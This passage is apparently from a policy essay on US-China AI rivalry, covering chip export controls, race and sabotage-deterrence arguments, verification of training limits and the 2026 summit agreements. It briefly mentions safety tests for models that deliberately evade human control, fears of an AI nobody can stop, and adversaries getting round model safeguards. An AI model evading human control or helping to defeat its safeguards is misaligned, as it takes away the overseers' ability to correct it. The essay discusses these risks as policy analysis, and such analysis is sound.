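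US policy after that was erratic. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. The Trump administration also reversed restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and later allowed some sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. Beijing's responses are harder to interpret because the policy kept changing.

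Washington tightened its chip controls again on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies had been legally renting Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also restricts chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

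The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), presented this rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits, although it also called the chips "super intelligence" technology. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and accused Washington of suppressing Chinese high-tech industry, as Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026) reports. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for talks, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). That request is weak evidence against Werner's "necessarily", since Beijing still wanted to negotiate after four years of exclusion.

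The rule may slow Chinese laboratories considerably. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already late with its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. During the delay it released a smaller model with a new design, the same kind of adaptation as R1, and it says this model performs as well as models about three times the size.

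The export controls have slowed Chinese AI but sped up Chinese chipmaking. This supports a narrower claim than restrainers usually make, because it does not show that the controls led Beijing to make AGI its goal. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends mostly on when AGI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, as Aschenbrenner expects, a delay now is valuable and a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s hardly matters. If it is decades away, Washington has given up much of its future leverage for a temporary lead.

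### What would a lead buy?

Race advocates reply that China would build AGI anyway. In the table's terms, they think Beijing is in a prisoner's dilemma. China's long effort to make its own chips gives their view some support, but its interest in AGI has been much weaker, and a government that wants independence from American suppliers does not necessarily want a race to superintelligence.

Supporters of racing have a better argument about safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness agrees that a close race would be terribly dangerous, and concludes that America needs a bigger lead. He thinks that with a lead of two months, the United States would rush through the intelligence explosion with no margin for caution. With two years, it could use part of that lead to stop for six months at a critical moment, or to give much of its computing power to research on keeping AI under control.

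This is a serious argument, because holding back would not make anyone safer if a less careful country then got there first. But it depends on a lead far larger than the present one of some months. It also assumes that sprinting would widen the lead, although China can copy much of what American companies discover and might sprint in response. And the leader would have to be willing to use up its lead on safety work while unsure how close its rival was. A two-year lead would bring back the risk of attack, because China would see that it was losing and might still have time to act.

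Aschenbrenner hopes America could prevent this by offering China a deal once China is losing the race. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its programme. But China would have to trust a promise that America could by then break with few consequences.

Gwern's *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* considers what the winner could do with a lead of only a year. The first AGI would show every other government that AGI was possible, and they would start to copy it. Before China caught up, the United States could hack Chinese AI projects, threaten air strikes, license its system to Beijing, or just enjoy a year of very fast economic growth. Gwern doubts that any government would carry out the drastic options, and compares them to John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow, which might have preserved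 America's nuclear monopoly but was never going to happen.

This is a strong objection to racing for a short lead. It is weaker if superintelligence improves itself so quickly that a year's lead would make a country unassailable, as Aschenbrenner believes might happen. But the United States would then have to use its advantage to stop China from catching up, and Chinese leaders would be right to fear that it would.

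### Deterrence by sabotage

AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, and Eric Schmidt reject both a race for an AI monopoly and a voluntary pause. Schmidt is the more surprising co-author, because the think tank he funds had called for several Manhattan-style AI programmes only months earlier. The three argue that a project to win a monopoly would be easy to see from space and that China would not wait passively for it to succeed. They are just as sceptical of a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger one, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

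They propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of a model, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Burying it would not help much, since construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could interfere in the meantime. The three authors think this is already roughly the situation, and that governments should make it more stable by stating clearly what would trigger an attack and building data centres far from cities.

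Deterrence of this kind could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, even if neither government is kind or honest. Racing alone is worth 4 in the prisoner's dilemma above. An even chance that rivals will disable the project and leave its owner with only 1 would lower that to 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from mutual restraint.

But each side would have to know what the other regarded as a bid for dominance, and Wright doubts that they would. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but the purpose of a data centre is not obvious from outside. He suspects that China finds the chip controls, which all three authors support, more threatening than Washington realizes, and he thinks American officials have historically been bad at seeing a rival's point of view. The three authors themselves write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence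 are already under way, which makes his worry more pressing. If so, Beijing already has possible targets, and American companies have no clear way of knowing which step would provoke an attack.

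## What do restrainers want instead, and could it work?

Restrainers who reject the race mostly want détente, a broad easing of tension that goes beyond any single agreement. Robert Wright (2023) argued for it in *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI*, a Washington Post essay published that June. He wrote that regulating AI internationally would require detailed, intrusive monitoring and frequent changes to the rules. Both are harder in a cold war, when each side tends to see inspectors as spies and proposed rule changes as tricks. He therefore wanted Washington to organize its foreign policy around AI instead of the rivalry, and to restore something like the relations it had with China twenty years earlier.

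In a slightly different version for his newsletter, *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (2023), Wright compared the change he wanted to the one that followed George Kennan's 1947 article on containing the Soviet Union, though his would be a turn toward engagement. He thought mass unemployment and better tools for hackers and manipulators were reason enough for the change, even for readers who don't expect AI to wipe out humanity. He also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who hoped the United States and China would cooperate and pointed to the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. That precedent is awkward for Wright because Washington and Moscow signed those agreements during a cold war.

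### Détente or narrow deals

Some hawks who worry about AI safety draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They think the United States can make narrow deals with China while treating it as an enemy, as it did with the Soviet Union. Wright's July 2026 article in NonZero Newsletter, *The coming US-China rapprochement*, discusses one of them, the policy analyst Jeremie Harris. The Trump administration had just kept two powerful models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, off the market for weeks while it assessed their risks. Harris considers such caution sensible because he is certain that China would get around the models' safeguards and use them for cyberattacks. But if Washington regularly delays releases, China can use the time to catch up. Harris sees two possible solutions, either an enforceable, verifiable treaty or "sub-threshold warfare", meaning sabotage and pressure short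 of open war. He admits that verifying a treaty would be "very hard".

Wright welcomes the conclusion but thinks such narrowly targeted cooperation will not be enough. He expects that the two countries will need to coordinate policy ever more closely, within a relationship of deep economic, cultural and scientific ties. Those ties would also produce what he calls "organic transparency", meaning that each side learns about the other informally because their people trade, study and do research together.

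The Cold War partly supports each of them. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests above ground in 1963, less than a year after they nearly went to war over Cuba. They agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, during détente, and could check those limits by satellite. They began inspecting each other's missile bases only after a 1987 treaty, when relations were improving fast. So enemies can make simple deals, but the most intrusive monitoring came only once tension had eased. An AI treaty might need that kind of monitoring from the start.

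Organic transparency is harder to judge. The Quincy Institute's Denis Simon, a specialist in Chinese science, says the number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen from 372,000 in 2019 to under 250,000, and the number of Americans studying in China from about 15,000 to 2,000. If Wright is correct, both governments are losing knowledge that no treaty would replace. But hawks can answer that closer contact would also help AI know-how leak, and that China would staff a secret laboratory with people who had no foreign colleagues. Engagement would probably reveal more about the general direction of Chinese AI than about cheating.

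Simon gave those figures at a panel that Quincy held on 11 May 2026, days before Trump flew to Beijing. In the transcript, Quincy Institute's *Trump Returns to Beijing* (2026), he was the only one of the three specialists who discussed AI in any detail. He had attended four large meetings on AI in China over the previous few months and found strong interest in a joint way of managing its uses, though he did not expect the two countries to develop AI together. He thought military applications were the natural place to begin. Chinese participants preferred to work through the United Nations, though he conceded that this was a poor starting point in Washington. Some told him that it might take a small AI problem to bring the two governments together.

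The others focused on the wider relationship. Jake Werner wanted officials to meet regularly again so that leaders would have agreements ready to sign. He also wanted to admit Chinese investment in batteries, robotics and electric cars on condition that it brought technology, local suppliers and decent wages. This was consistent with the economic re-engagement he proposed that month in *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship* (Werner 2026). Michael Swaine wanted serious talks on crisis communication, mainly because of Taiwan. None of the three proposed a limit on training or computing power, or explained how to verify one. They described how to make agreement possible but left most of the content of an AI agreement to others.

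### What would each side have to check?

The easiest thing to agree on is a hotline for AI incidents, such as an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. A hotline wouldn't limit either country's AI or require inspections. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other. Arms control, by contrast, involves agreed limits and usually some way of checking them. The two governments would still have to settle what counts as an incident and who answers the calls. A call could still go unanswered, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

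A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is nearly as easy to make, since neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The promise is impossible to verify, because no nuclear power would open its command software to a rival. It is also vague, since an officer with thirty seconds to approve an AI's recommendation is still technically in control. However, a government would gain little by cheating, so the promise may be worth having even without inspectors.

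Shared safety tests would go further. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Matt Sheehan suggests that the two countries exchange methods for testing whether a model can design new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. But knowing how to test for an ability can help someone build it, so his rule of thumb is to share techniques that help safety far more than capability. In his example, if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, America would probably want even its adversaries to use it. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* favours a jointly funded safety institute, modelled on a research centre that American and Soviet scientists shared during the Cold War.

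Each government would want to know whether the other ran the tests, especially on unreleased models. Sheehan does not think they need to trust each other for this. He says a long technical conversation often makes clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. That is much weaker evidence than an inspection, but it could matter in the trust dilemma, where a government holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. Learning that the rival is taking precautions makes restraint more attractive.

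Limits on training are the hardest to verify. Missiles are large and take months to build, and their silos can be counted from satellite images, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could count the chips, which are physical and scarce, but they would also have to know what the chips were doing and for how long.

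Suppose a treaty banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days. A cheater with 10,000 chips could reach it in about nine and a half months, so inspectors would have to watch more than the largest sites. Now suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to a third each year, roughly the pace that Aschenbrenner described. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take a ninth as many, and the cluster of 10,000 chips could train it in 32 days without breaking the treaty. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit and watch smaller and smaller clusters.

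Wright's argument is strongest here, because a treaty like this needs the intrusive monitoring and frequent revision he described in 2023. Companies would have to let a rival power examine records of what their most valuable machines were doing, and the inspectors might steal the information. Aschenbrenner's objection to an early treaty is also strongest here, because one hidden training run might be decisive.

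### Would China sign?

Bill Drexel, in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), expects talks with China to achieve little because of its "diplomatic intransigence". He rates the potential for cooperation as medium-low on catastrophic risks, low on the rules of war and genetic engineering, and negligible on how states use AI to govern. He also thinks an uncooperative China nearly equal to the United States would be dangerous because it would lower standards for everyone, and he concludes that the United States needs "decisive technical superiority". He would still keep talking to China about AI in nuclear command and, more discreetly, about AI safety.

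Drexel may be right about Chinese diplomacy, but his remedy assumes that America can get a decisive lead and keep it. The lead is now some months, and rivals copy quickly. If the lead stays that small, the United States will have to live with the near-equality that Drexel fears, which would make even a modest agreement more valuable.

Fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, were similarly doubtful just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) collects their forecasts. Kevin Allison expected at most a working group, a hotline or a framework for later talks, because the two governments mean different things by risk and Beijing's main concern is protecting the Party. Elly Rostoum recalled the mid-2010s deal in which both countries promised to stop hacking each other, which she said has no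 force now, if it ever did. Emily Otto was more hopeful about one risk, an AI that nobody can stop, since neither government would want that however it defined safety. She proposed that America begin without waiting for China's agreement, by forbidding its laboratories to automate their research completely.

The historian Niall Ferguson, a Hoover Institution fellow outside the restraint camp, thinks China has a stronger reason to negotiate. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026) calls for a new détente based on AI arms control. Anthropic's Mythos finds security flaws that people missed for decades, and Ferguson fears that Xi will see American models like it as preparation for a crippling cyberattack. Xi might then act first by taking control of the Taiwan Strait, perhaps without an invasion, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. Ferguson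 wants the two countries to use their shared dominance of AI to keep Mythos-level models from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did with nuclear weapons.

He argues that China needs limits now because it is behind and vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was vulnerable too, and it responded by building more missiles. As he acknowledges, it was not ready to discuss limits on them until it had caught up. China has long refused to join nuclear arms talks with Washington and Moscow, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. His non-proliferation plan also has a practical problem, because nobody can collect the copies once a company publishes a model's weights. Beijing would therefore have to restrain Chinese companies that now give strong models away.

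Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) that Beijing will never accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They say Washington should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a deal that binds both sides. Neither is a conventional hawk, and in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) they had proposed that the two governments jointly back a single laboratory.

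Their plan conflicts with Werner's view that exclusion leads to conflict. The threat would also work only if Beijing believed that Washington would drop it after signing, which is hard to believe after years of chip controls. Sheehan objects to this sort of bargaining for a different reason. He would reject a Chinese offer to do more on safety in return for chips, because he thinks a government that treats safety as a concession will do it badly. He is probably right about shared tests, which depend on sincere effort. A limit on computing power would depend less on China's motives, because inspectors would check how it used its chips. If those inspections worked, offering to relax chip controls might be the only way to get such a limit.

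### What have the two governments agreed so far?

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and published no agreement. That November, according to the White House's written account, which Lonergan quotes, Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is still the most specific written agreement on military AI between the two governments, and they reached it two years into the American chip controls, when no détente was in sight.

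After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments also claimed to have achieved strategic stability, but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares their written accounts and finds that they meant different things by it. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating the AI talks, and expected them to lean toward export controls. This makes the bargaining that Sheehan warns against more likely.

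The two governments put more in writing at the September summit in Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government wrote that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that humans must keep control of it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications, which Swaine had called for in May.

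Lonergan points out that none of this came with verification or enforcement. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, writes that the hotline may mean only that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice premier will answer each other's calls.

The leaders' public statements that week were further apart than the documents. Xi said that people must always control the development of AI, while Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Two days earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that America "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. These statements complicate Drexel's account, in which China is the obstacle. But Xi could praise human control without giving anything up while Trump was refusing to negotiate limits, so Xi's statement does not show what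 he would sign.

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This agreement would cover far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it didn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It isn't clear what makes an operation "major", or whether an officer who approves a list of targets chosen by AI counts as involved.

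So far Allison's forecast has held up well. The hawks who favour narrow deals can also claim some support, since the talks continued even though Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. But in two and a half years the two governments have made no agreement that would require inspections. Wright would blame the hostility between the governments, while Drexel would say that China would refuse inspections even if relations were good. The present thaw is too shallow to show which of them is right. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) predicts that the new chip rules and an unfinished tariff deal will strain it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle the tariffs.
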